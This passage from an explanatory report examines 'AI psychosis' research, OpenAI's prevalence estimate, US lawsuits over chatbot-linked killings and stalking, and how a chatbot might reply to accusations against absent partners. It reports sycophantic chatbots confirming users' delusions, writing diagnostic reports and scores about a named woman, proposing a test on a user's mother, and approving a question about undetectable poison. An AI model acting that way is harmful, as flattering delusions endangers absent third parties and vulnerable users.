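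Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but that period makes up 57 per cent of the study, and far more people were using chatbots by then. Clinicians named ChatGPT in only 15 cases. Bergson and colleagues say that their design can't establish causation. They also counted a patient as a case only if someone thought the chatbot had made the psychosis worse, so their case count already depends on a judgement about causation.

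Neither study's published results show how many patients had delusions about a partner or parent, or whether any of them hurt someone.

### Half a million users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users and 0.01 per cent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that this is about 560,000 people a week, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

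Many of the people in OpenAI's estimate may not be ill. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that only one user in 10,000, or 80,000 people, really showed such signs. A detector that caught 90% of them would find 72,000. If it also wrongly flagged six in every 10,000 other users, it would add about 480,000 false alarms, bringing the total close to OpenAI's estimate. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its figure for false alarms.

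Even if all 560,000 people are ill, the number doesn't show what made them ill. The table compares three explanations, using invented rates for people who don't use ChatGPT.

| Explanation | Users with signs, per 10,000 | Non-users with signs, per 10,000 | Users whose signs ChatGPT caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT has no effect | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| ChatGPT doubles the risk | 7 | 3.5 | 280,000 |
| People who are becoming ill turn to ChatGPT more | 7 | 3.5 | 0 |

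OpenAI's estimate is consistent with all three explanations. A survey of non-users could rule out the first if it found the lower rate, but it couldn't distinguish between the other two. To do that, researchers would have to know whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first.

*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) reports a July 2025 survey of about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 25, which used a screening questionnaire to identify those at elevated risk of psychosis. The elevated-risk group was no more likely than the others to have tried a chatbot. Among those who had tried one, 22 per cent of the elevated-risk group used one several times a day, compared with 10 per cent of the others, and their odds of seeing it as a therapist were about three times as high. A single survey can't show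 whether heavy use raised the risk or people at risk sought out something to talk to. But if merely using a chatbot were dangerous, one would expect elevated risk to be more common among people who had tried one, and the survey didn't find that.

The figures are also consistent with chatbots causing harm. If ChatGPT had caused or worsened the symptoms of one in a hundred of the 560,000 people, that would be 5,600 people in a single week.

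### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Psychiatrists who publicly disagree about AI psychosis agree more than the headlines suggest. Østergaard, one of the most worried, says a causal link is difficult to prove. Sarma is among the more sceptical, but he thinks a chatbot could make an episode worse or bring it on earlier. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, though he says nobody knows for sure.

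Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, reviewed 20 press reports and concluded that chatbots may validate or amplify delusions, especially in people already vulnerable to psychosis. He is unsure whether they can cause psychosis in anyone else. Some researchers think the press exaggerates the idea that AI causes psychosis, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii trag un semnal de alarmă*, a Romanian news report on his review. Morrin is still grateful to reporters for noticing the pattern before it appeared in academic journals.

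Morrin prefers the term "AI-associated delusions", while Sarma prefers "AI-associated psychosis". Morrin's term may be too narrow, since the girl in Aquilina's report also hallucinated, but she is only one patient and had a fever. Morrin has since co-written a case report, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), about a man whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The report attributes the episode to a substance he had taken and gives the chatbot a lesser role.

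These researchers disagree more about how much vulnerability matters. Sceptics stress that most patients were already at risk. Two other psychiatrists, quoted in tportal's *AI chatbotovi pod povećalom*, a Croatian report on the same review, give reasons to doubt that these patients would have become ill anyway. Kwame McKenzie, of the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Canada, points out that many people with early signs of psychotic thinking never develop the full disorder. Ragy Girgis of Columbia University is most concerned about a half-held belief becoming a complete conviction, because that is hard to reverse. If both are right, a chatbot that agrees at the wrong time could do lasting harm to a vulnerable person who would otherwise have recovered.

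They also disagree about how much proof is needed before acting. Østergaard thinks the evidence already justifies warning people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder about chatbots, and regulating the companies. That view is defensible even if causation remains unproven, because a warning has few downsides and the possible harm is severe. Concluding that a chatbot caused a particular killing would still require evidence about the person who committed it.

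### Data that would settle it

For an individual case, the most useful evidence would be the complete chat log, including deleted conversations and stored memory notes, compared with a dated history of the person's symptoms from relatives, doctors and old messages. Together they would show whether the person or the chatbot first named the victim, and whether the person held the belief before the chats began. Sarma's group has begun something similar by inviting patients at its university's clinics to share their chat logs, which it will compare with what it knows of their mental health. People who think they are under surveillance may be the least willing to share their logs.

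Researchers need comparison groups to find out whether chatbots raise the risk in general. They could take people in a first psychotic episode and similar people without one, then compare their chatbot use before the first symptoms appeared. The Danish and Vanderbilt studies have no comparison group. For stalking, researchers might compare people who harassed a former partner with people who went through an equally bitter breakup and left the other person alone.

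Another test is whether fewer users show signs of delusions after a sycophantic model is withdrawn or replaced, as should happen if sycophancy makes delusions worse. OpenAI withdrew an unusually sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, replaced GPT-4o as the default that August and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. One hospital sees too few cases to detect such a drop. Vanderbilt recorded about two every three months, and it would take years to tell a halving of that rate from chance.

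OpenAI could do it much sooner, since a 5 per cent fall in its weekly figure would be 28,000 people. In October 2025 it reported that clinicians had found 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies from its updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. It did not report whether fewer users showed signs of psychosis after the update. That comparison would require using the same detector before and after, and OpenAI warns that its methods keep changing. The comparison could also mislead, because users may mention their delusions less often to a less agreeable chatbot while still having them.

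A randomised trial would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could give some users a more sceptical chatbot and leave the rest with the standard one, though it would be unethical to make a chatbot more sycophantic towards people with delusions. Even a large trial would probably include too few stalkings or killings to measure any effect on them. Studying those would require police and courts to record chatbot use routinely, even when it seems irrelevant to the case.

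## What does the law say about a company's liability to the person harmed?

As of late November 2026, no court is known to have held an AI developer liable to a third party for what a chatbot told its user. Several people are asking American courts to do so, but judges have ruled only on preliminary questions, such as whether two lawsuits about the same deaths can proceed at the same time.

| Case | Person harmed | Court | Latest reported step |
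|---|---|---|---|
| Adams estate | Suzanne Adams, killed by her son | California state court | February 2026: a judge coordinated it with 11 other suits |
| Soelberg estate | Soelberg, the user, who killed himself | Federal court in San Francisco | April 2026: a judge let it proceed |
| Doe | A woman whose ex-boyfriend harassed her | California state court | April 2026: a judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended |
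| Gates | A man who says his wife poisoned him | California state court | Autumn 2026: he filed his complaint |
| Florida State University | Strangers shot on a campus | Federal court in Florida | November 2026: OpenAI asked for dismissal of the amended suits |

Coordination puts similar lawsuits before one judge without merging them. In its February order, the Superior Court of California also paused all 12 cases until a trial judge was assigned and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. OpenAI supported coordination and the Adams estate opposed it. The order doesn't give the estate's reasons, but the lawyers who requested coordination described their cases as involving consumers injured or killed through using ChatGPT, whereas Adams was killed by a user.

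OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the Soelberg suit because the Adams suit was already pending. He refused, deciding only that both suits may proceed. In the ruling, quoted by Legal Newsline, he wrote that whether GPT-4o encouraged harm to others in a way that caused Adams's death isn't necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide.

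The Florida suits may produce the first ruling on a third party's claim, though they don't involve a partner or parent. Police say Phoenix Ikner, then a student, killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty. In May 2026 the widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the victims, sued OpenAI. A survivor, Reese Gourley, later filed her own suit (DeBois, 2026, *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*). Chabba's family alleges that ChatGPT accepted Ikner's framing, encouraged his delusions and advised him on weapons and timing (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim’s family alleges in new lawsuit*). OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers available from public sources and didn't encourage anything illegal.

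*OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 25 November 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the court to dismiss the amended suits because established law doesn't recognise such claims. If the judge agrees, the plaintiffs lose even if everything they allege is true.

The filing date of the Gates suit is uncertain. Berg (2026) and other reporters covered it as new on 5 November, but *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) had listed it on 18 October among suits filed on 14 October. The October date is probably right, unless Gates's lawyers refiled. The lawyers expect the case to join the coordinated proceeding.

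### A victim who never used the product

A third party's legal claims look much like a user's. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a user sues over harm to himself, alleging design defect, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. Doe makes all of these claims too, but she has to prove different things.

A user has accepted OpenAI's terms, so the company can blame him for breaking them. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI, the company attributed his death partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Adams and Doe took no part in the conversations about them and accepted no terms for those conversations. OpenAI can argue that the user's misuse caused their injuries, but not that they misused the product themselves.

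But victims have to show that the company is responsible for harm that another person inflicted. They also start with less evidence, because they may need a court order to see the user's conversations, which the user can usually download.

A plaintiff doesn't need to have bought or used a product to sue its manufacturer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed a driver to sue the maker of a car that had crossed the road and hit hers. It reasoned that bystanders need at least as much protection as buyers because they have no chance to inspect the product. That reasoning fits Doe, who couldn't see GPT-4o's responses to her ex-boyfriend. But the car in *Elmore* allegedly had a mechanical failure, whereas Doe's ex-boyfriend chose to send the reports about her.

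### What the plaintiffs have to prove

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that the plaintiffs rely on familiar legal doctrines in a new situation. The table gives simplified versions of the main doctrines under California law.

| Theory | What the plaintiff has to prove |
|---|---|
| Design defect | The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or the risks of its design outweighed the benefits, and the design was a substantial factor in the harm |
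| Failure to warn | The company knew or could have known of a risk that ordinary users wouldn't recognise, gave no adequate warning, and so contributed substantially to the harm |
| Negligence | The company owed the victim reasonable care, failed to take it and thereby caused the harm |
| Negligent entrustment | The company supplied something to a person it knew, or should have known, was unfit to use it safely, and his unfitness led to the harm |
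| Duty to warn | The company had a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim, should have recognised a serious danger and didn't take reasonable steps to protect the victim |

#### Design defect

In a strict liability claim for a defective design, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Doe's lawyers argue that GPT-4o was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. They also claim that OpenAI removed safeguards against false premises, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). The consumer-expectations test is a poor fit here, because many people may expect a chatbot to take their side in a quarrel.

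The risk-benefit test could help Doe more. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that a product's design contributed to her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Doe could point to later models that flatter users less. OpenAI could answer that a chatbot which readily accepts people's accounts also helps those who truthfully describe abuse.

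OpenAI may avoid both tests if ChatGPT isn't legally a product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that the company makes this argument in the Florida suits. In the coordinated California cases, it has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026). OpenAI can cite *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two mushroom pickers became critically ill after relying on a reference book. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product for strict liability purposes.

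The main ruling in favour of plaintiffs came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who had used the companion app Character.AI. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, treated the app as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Plaintiffs suing OpenAI therefore have a reason to base their claims on general features of ChatGPT, such as its sycophancy or memory. But their best evidence is often a particular sentence, such as ChatGPT's remark that Adams was behaving like someone protecting a surveillance asset. The more a claim depends on what that sentence meant, the more it resembles a complaint about the contents of a book rather than the design of a product.

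Even if ChatGPT is a service, the plaintiffs can still sue for negligence. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube, and that the design had contributed substantially to a user's mental health problems, according to Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026). The verdict shows jurors can accept a claim about addictive design, but the plaintiff in that case was the user, not a third party.

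The Adams estate is also suing Microsoft, alleging that it reviewed and approved GPT-4o before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case*. *Garcia* offers some support for suing a partner company. Tech Justice Law, which represented Setzer's mother, says Conway found she had sufficiently alleged that Google significantly assisted Character.AI and knew of the harms.

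#### Failure to warn

Doe says OpenAI should have warned people that ChatGPT could validate false beliefs about real individuals. She has to show that a warning would have made a difference. Her ex-boyfriend would probably have ignored it, since he cited ChatGPT's score as proof of his sanity. But a well-publicised warning might have led relatives and friends to take his constant use of the chatbot more seriously. Whether OpenAI should also have warned Doe herself that he had become dangerous depends on whether it had a duty to protect her from him.

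#### Negligent entrustment

A standard example of negligent entrustment is lending a car to someone who is obviously drunk. According to Doe's complaint, OpenAI's automated system shut down her ex-boyfriend's account in August 2025 for activity related to "Mass Casualty Weapons", and an employee restored it the next day. In November she told the company that he was stalking her and using ChatGPT to write reports about her. OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but allegedly let him keep his access.

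Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer not involved in the case, told Daily Journal that the employee's decision is much harder to defend than the chatbot's behaviour. A claim based on that decision also doesn't require Doe to prove that GPT-4o caused the man's delusions, because OpenAI allegedly already had reason to think he was dangerous. A flag about weapons didn't necessarily show that he was stalking an ex-girlfriend, but Doe told OpenAI about the stalking in her November report.

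The months after that report are therefore the strongest part of her claim, but they raise a problem with causation because he could have sent most of the later threats without ChatGPT. She would need to show that his continued access led to new reports or made the harassment worse. A court also might not extend a rule about cars and guns to an online account.

The Lines complaint also alleges negligent undertaking. Someone who offers to protect another person and does it carelessly can be liable if the carelessness increases the danger or if someone relied on the offer. This theory might apply to OpenAI's promise to Doe of "appropriate action", especially if she delayed seeking help elsewhere because of it. The Volokh Conspiracy's summary of her claims includes neither negligent undertaking nor defamation, although the reports accuse her of abuse by name.

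#### Emotional distress and unlicensed psychology

Gates brings nine claims, according to CBS News, including intentional infliction of emotional distress. In California, that claim normally requires that the defendant directed outrageous conduct at the plaintiff, or acted outrageously in his presence while aware of him. The claim looks weak because OpenAI probably knew of Gates, if at all, only through what his wife typed.

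Doe also argues that OpenAI practised psychology without a licence when ChatGPT produced reports on her mental state. Mubasher considers this the most viable new theory in her complaint and says he knows of nobody who has tested it against an AI company. Doe brings the claim under California's unfair competition law, which mainly provides injunctions and the return of lost money. If she won on this claim, she could probably stop such reports more easily than recover damages for her fear and humiliation.

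### The duty to warn and *Tarasoff*

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. Campus police detained him briefly and released him. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or by professional standards should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. The therapist might have to warn the victim or call the police.

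Tarasoff had no relationship with the psychologist, so the case shows that a duty arising from one person's conversations can protect someone else. Doe's lawyers could argue that OpenAI's relationship with her ex-boyfriend was similar to the psychologist's with his patient, because he confided in ChatGPT for months and received psychological assessments from it. OpenAI could answer that, unlike a therapist, it never agreed to treat him, and that its staff don't read most of the conversations ChatGPT has with its hundreds of millions of users.

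A bad outcome alone doesn't create such a duty. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court held that a person suing over a failure to protect her from someone else must first show a special relationship, unless the defendant helped to create the danger. Courts consider policy reasons for limiting the duty only after that step. Doe therefore needs a special relationship if OpenAI merely failed to warn her, but she can argue that ordinary negligence law applies if ChatGPT increased the danger by writing the reports or strengthening his beliefs.

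California has also narrowed the rule for therapists. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The court found no duty to warn because the threat did not identify a victim. Under a later statute, therapists can be liable for failing to protect others only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable person.

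Doe comes closest to meeting these conditions because she identified herself to OpenAI, and her ex-boyfriend later used ChatGPT to encode a message that her lawyers call a death threat. Soelberg named his mother, but his published chats contain no threat to kill her. The people shot in Florida were strangers. A Florida appeals court also refused to impose a *Tarasoff* duty on a psychiatrist in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991).

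OpenAI says it couldn't have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow's complaint claims that the conversations taken together "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that he planned to harm people (quoted in EIN Presswire, 2026, *LAWSUIT*), though possibly no human was reading them. Courts have not yet decided whether a company should know what a person reading its chat logs would have understood.

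There is less dispute about what OpenAI knew before a shooter killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026. Gold reports that OpenAI staff had flagged the shooter's account internally, and that Altman apologised for not alerting the authorities. The seven families who have sued may find it easier to show that OpenAI recognised a danger, but they would still need to show that it had a legal duty to protect them.

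### The user's crime as the cause

A defendant may escape liability if someone else's deliberate crime was a superseding cause, meaning an event that breaks the legal connection between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. A crime doesn't break that connection if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a broken lock on a flat in a building with frequent break-ins can't escape liability just because a burglar caused the harm.

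The question is therefore whether OpenAI should have foreseen that some users would attack the people they discussed with ChatGPT. The plaintiffs can cite the company's admission that its April 2025 update was fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. But OpenAI withdrew that update about three months before Soelberg killed his mother, and very few of its users attack anyone. Robert Tauler, another outside lawyer, told Daily Journal that causation in Doe's case is "very attenuated".

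Courts have considered similar arguments about older media. In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), parents of girls killed in a Kentucky school shooting sued the makers of video games and of the film *The Basketball Diaries*. A federal appeals court found the killings too unforeseeable for the companies to be liable, and it also rejected the product claims. Plaintiffs can counter with *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to reach him, and one of them killed another motorist by forcing him off the road. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the station should have expected reckless driving.

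ChatGPT is more like the radio station than a film in that it responded to what Soelberg was doing at the time, as when it advised him about the printer. But the teenagers didn't mean to kill anyone, and the radio station told its listeners to hurry, whereas no published chat shows ChatGPT telling Soelberg to hurt his mother.

OpenAI argues in Florida that it isn't liable when people use factual information, which they can often find elsewhere, to commit crimes. That defense is stronger when a chatbot explains how a gun works than when it confirms a delusion. Gates alleges something between the two, in which the information requested may be public but the chatbot also approved of the user's motives. According to Hindustan Times, a screenshot in his complaint shows his wife apparently asking whether a plant poison would show up in an autopsy, and ChatGPT replying that she was asking "for exactly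 the right reason".

#### Dividing the damages

California juries divide responsibility for damages by percentage, although percentages make little sense as a measure of causation. Each negligent party can be liable for all of the financial losses, but pays only its own share of the compensation for harms such as suffering or the loss of a relative's companionship.

Suppose a jury awards $2 million for financial losses and $8 million for non-financial losses, and assigns 10 per cent of the fault to the company and 90 per cent to the killer. On a negligence claim, the company would owe all of the $2 million and 10 per cent of the $8 million, or $2.8 million in total. The victim's family might never collect the remaining $7.2 million, because the killer may be dead or have no money.

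### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), a man sued the dating app because his ex-boyfriend had used fake profiles to send strangers to his home and workplace. The man had complained to Grindr many times. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his main claims under Section 230 because they depended on what the ex-boyfriend had posted.

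Doe's situation is similar, except that ChatGPT apparently wrote most of the reports about her. If OpenAI's model created the text, it is hard to argue that someone else provided the information. OpenAI could reply that the accusations came from the ex-boyfriend and the model only arranged them. That argument is more convincing for the message the model converted into Base64 than for a score of 26 per cent that he may not have supplied. According to National Law Review, a Section 230 defence is highly unlikely to succeed for AI companies, but no appeals court is known to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own replies.

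### Is a chatbot's reply protected speech?

The First Amendment limits both direct censorship and damages for speech. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that courts had dismissed earlier suits over music, films and video games, and that a ruling against it would restrict the public's right to receive speech.

Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She left that question open for later in the case, and her decision doesn't bind other judges, so the ruling was less final than the title of *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) suggests. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so an appeal in that case is unlikely.

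OpenAI faces the same dispute in Florida, where Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow has opposed a free-speech defence. Even if a chatbot's replies are speech, the company can be liable for some of them. In *Weirum*, the California Supreme Court rejected the radio station's free-speech defence because the case concerned the foreseeable physical danger its broadcast had created. A company could more easily defend a general opinion about manipulative partners than a personalised instruction that puts someone in danger.

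#### The order to suspend an account

In Doe's case, the free-speech dispute so far concerns her ex-boyfriend's access to ChatGPT. On 13 April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep his account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI said it had suspended the account on 8 April.

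OpenAI objected that blocking someone from a service used to obtain information could violate his rights, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access*, Eugene Volokh agrees that the order raises serious First Amendment concerns. The man wasn't a party to the case and had no chance to object. Volokh argues that OpenAI may close an account on its own initiative, but a judge's order to close it is government action. He asks whether a court could likewise cut someone off from Gmail.

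Volokh's objection to the procedure is strong, since the man could have been notified and given a lawyer. The comparison with *Packingham* is weaker, because the law in that case covered a whole class of people and many websites, while Kahn's order applied to one man and one company for about three weeks, after Doe had presented evidence of harassment. Volokh accepts that such an emergency order may be justifiable, especially if a court has found that the person committed a crime and is seriously mentally unwell.

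The outcome of the 6 May hearing is unclear from public reports. The order to hand over the logs may matter more in the long run than the suspension because, if OpenAI complied, Doe's lawyers now have the prompts that were missing from her complaint. The order did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

Doe also wants permanent changes to ChatGPT, including a ban on clinical or diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. The ban would stop reports like the ones about her. Depending on its wording, it could also stop ChatGPT from answering a woman who asks whether her husband's behaviour fits a pattern of abuse, which would make the free-speech objection much stronger.

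### New statutes and state lawsuits

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI therefore can't escape liability by saying that GPT-4o acted on its own when it confirmed a user's suspicions. Defendants can still raise other defences, including arguments about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. When a third party sues, the company's main argument is usually that a human being committed the crime, and AB 316 still allows that argument.

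The state's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect at the same time. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and must disclose that the chatbot isn't human where a reasonable person could be misled. People injured by a violation can sue for damages. The law doesn't require a similar protocol for threats against others, so someone in Doe's position would have trouble linking her injuries to a violation.

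In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and direct notices to users who had received harmful replies. The letter created no new legal duties. The proposed notices would have reached Soelberg but not his mother, because they would go only to users.

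Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states cite the encouragement of paranoia and delusions as one example of harm, and sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to make them dependent.

Because these claims focus on what OpenAI told the public, a state may be able to win without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular killing. Any penalties would normally go to the state rather than to people like Doe or Adams's family. But the attorneys general can demand internal documents, which, if they became public, could show whether OpenAI had foreseen that users might harm other people.

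## How should a chatbot respond to an accusation against someone who is absent?

Two women, Anna and Beth, send a chatbot the same message: "My husband has put something on my phone. He always knows where I've been, and he's telling our friends I'm crazy." Anna's husband has installed a tracking app and is turning her friends against her. Beth's husband has done neither, and she is developing a persecutory delusion. The chatbot has to reply without knowing which of them it is talking to.

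If a chatbot has to guess, it should guess that the accusation is true. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (Prama, Fudolig and colleagues, 2026) cites a World Health Organization estimate that about one in three women experience physical or sexual violence in their lifetime. Delusional disorder is far rarer, with a lifetime prevalence of about 0.2 per cent according to the DSM-5 and a tenth of that according to StatPearls. The comparison is crude, because delusions also occur in other illnesses and people with delusions may send a chatbot more messages than others do. But a chatbot that treated every accusation as a symptom would mostly be doubting people who were right.

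### What doubt costs someone who is telling the truth

Many abused people have already had the experience of not being believed. In *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, a Finnish woman describes calling a family counselling clinic or a church worker and being told, "Nonsense, try to get along." She thought a chatbot would never respond like that. An Italian participant said she had lacked the courage to tell anyone, and that a chat with someone she couldn't see would have been easier.

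The strangeness of an account is a poor guide to whether it is true, since true accounts can also sound delusional. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse*, British charities say that some survivors of organised and ritual abuse use ChatGPT to put their experiences into words before they tell a person. But many of the allegations made during the ritual abuse panics of the 1980s and 1990s were false.

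Chatbots differ greatly in what they recognise as abuse. Prama and colleagues took 475 posts from a Reddit relationship forum, all with a clear victim and perpetrator, rewrote each post for every combination of sexes, and gave them to four language models. OpenAI's model found partner violence in 12 to 17 per cent of the posts, depending on the combination, and Meta's Llama 4 found it in 31 to 40 per cent. No expert had judged the posts, so we don't know which model was more accurate. All four models recognised violence less often when a man accused a woman than when he accused another man.

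A chatbot can also be too charitable to the accused. The Safe and Together Institute, which campaigns for better child-protection work on domestic abuse, describes a legal document that a worker prepared with ChatGPT. The document called a child's doll a "notable strength" of the parents, although the father had used the doll for sexual purposes.

### Six ways to reply

#### Acknowledge the feeling without confirming the fact

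Clinicians generally try not to agree with a delusion or argue against it. They respond to the patient's fear and ask about it, which keeps the patient talking. A chatbot could write, "That sounds frightening, and I'd like to help you work out what's going on." This gives Beth sympathy without confirming her belief, but Anna may notice that the chatbot hasn't said it believes her. The chatbot can partly make up for this by adding something that is true for both women, such as "Nobody should track your phone without your consent, and if he's doing that, it isn't your fault."

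The word "if" doesn't make a reply safe by itself. ChatGPT told Soelberg that if his mother had poisoned him, it would deepen the betrayal, but it had already said that it believed him.

OpenAI published a sample reply to a user who says that aircraft are targeting him and stealing his thoughts. In it, the chatbot says that no outside force can do this and that stress can make "perfectly normal things feel hostile". The denial is appropriate because nobody can steal thoughts. But a husband can track a phone. If Anna said that her husband was tracking hers, and the chatbot replied that stress was making normal things feel hostile, it would be agreeing with what he tells her friends.

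#### Mention that it has heard only one side

This is useful to Beth because it warns her not to treat the chatbot's agreement as evidence. But if the chatbot opens with it, Anna may think the chatbot suspects her of lying. The chatbot would do better to present the problem as its own limitation: "I can't check your phone or ask him about it, so I can't tell you whether he's doing this."

Such a disclosure may have little effect. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) cites research on labels that warned users about a chatbot's sycophancy. The labels changed what people thought of the system but did not reliably reduce its influence on how right they felt or how willing they were to repair a relationship.

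#### Ask what else could explain it

Suggesting a kind motive, such as "Perhaps he's worried about you", makes excuses for Anna's abuser. It is more useful for the chatbot to ask how the husband could know where she has been. He might be using a shared account or a location setting that she once agreed to, or hearing from a talkative friend. The question may help Anna find out how he does it and help Beth find an ordinary explanation, although a firm delusion can survive many of those.

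Checking the phone can be dangerous for Anna. If she deletes a tracking app, her husband may notice, and she may lose evidence. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) put 2,797 questions from a Reddit forum on stalking to search engines, forums and chatbots, including two designed for survivors. The chatbots sometimes didn't mention the risk of escalation, the need to preserve evidence or specialist support.

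Beth risks becoming obsessed with searching for evidence. A trained person could examine the phone for either woman, and *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) mentions clinics that specialise in this kind of abuse.

#### Decline to diagnose the husband

In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* published psychiatrists' opinions on whether the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater was mentally fit for office. Goldwater sued and won. The American Psychiatric Association later adopted a rule, known as the Goldwater Rule, that psychiatrists should not give a professional opinion on a public figure without an examination and proper authorisation.

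Anna's husband isn't a public figure, so the American Psychological Association's ethics code is a closer match. Under the code, psychologists should examine people adequately before giving opinions on their psychological characteristics. If they can't, they should explain how the missing information affects their conclusions, and limit those conclusions. A chatbot that has never heard from the husband can't have examined him adequately. It hasn't examined Beth either, so it shouldn't tell her that she has a delusion.

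Anna loses little if the chatbot won't call her husband a narcissist. She needs to know that secretly tracking a partner and isolating her from her friends is abuse, and the chatbot can tell her this because it concerns conduct. Calling Beth's husband a narcissist would harm her more than refusing would harm Anna, since Beth could use the diagnosis to dismiss whatever he says in his defence.

#### Refuse to write reports about him

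A ban on psychological assessments and scores would have prevented the documents about Doe, but a ban on all documents about a named person would hurt Anna, who may need a statement for the police or for a protection order. The chatbot could offer to help either woman make a dated list of what she has seen and heard, in her own words. It should not suggest experiments on the husband like the one ChatGPT gave Soelberg when it told him to disconnect the printer and record his mother's reaction.

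An abuser may send the same message. CARE's *AI Chatbots can help abusers harass women, warns Refuge* (2026) reports that the domestic violence charity Refuge found that chatbots can help abusers stalk and harass their victims. In tests described in *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026), ChatGPT and Claude were less likely to refuse to justify digital abuse when the target was a partner rather than a stranger.

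#### Suggest help that suits either woman

If the chatbot recommends a psychiatrist straight away, Anna will think it is calling her crazy. If it recommends only a domestic violence helpline, Beth's illness may go unnoticed. It can suggest the helpline and also ask about sleep, because fear keeps people awake whatever its cause, and a doctor who sees Beth about insomnia may recognise her other symptoms. A trusted friend is often a good suggestion, but Anna's friends may side with her husband.

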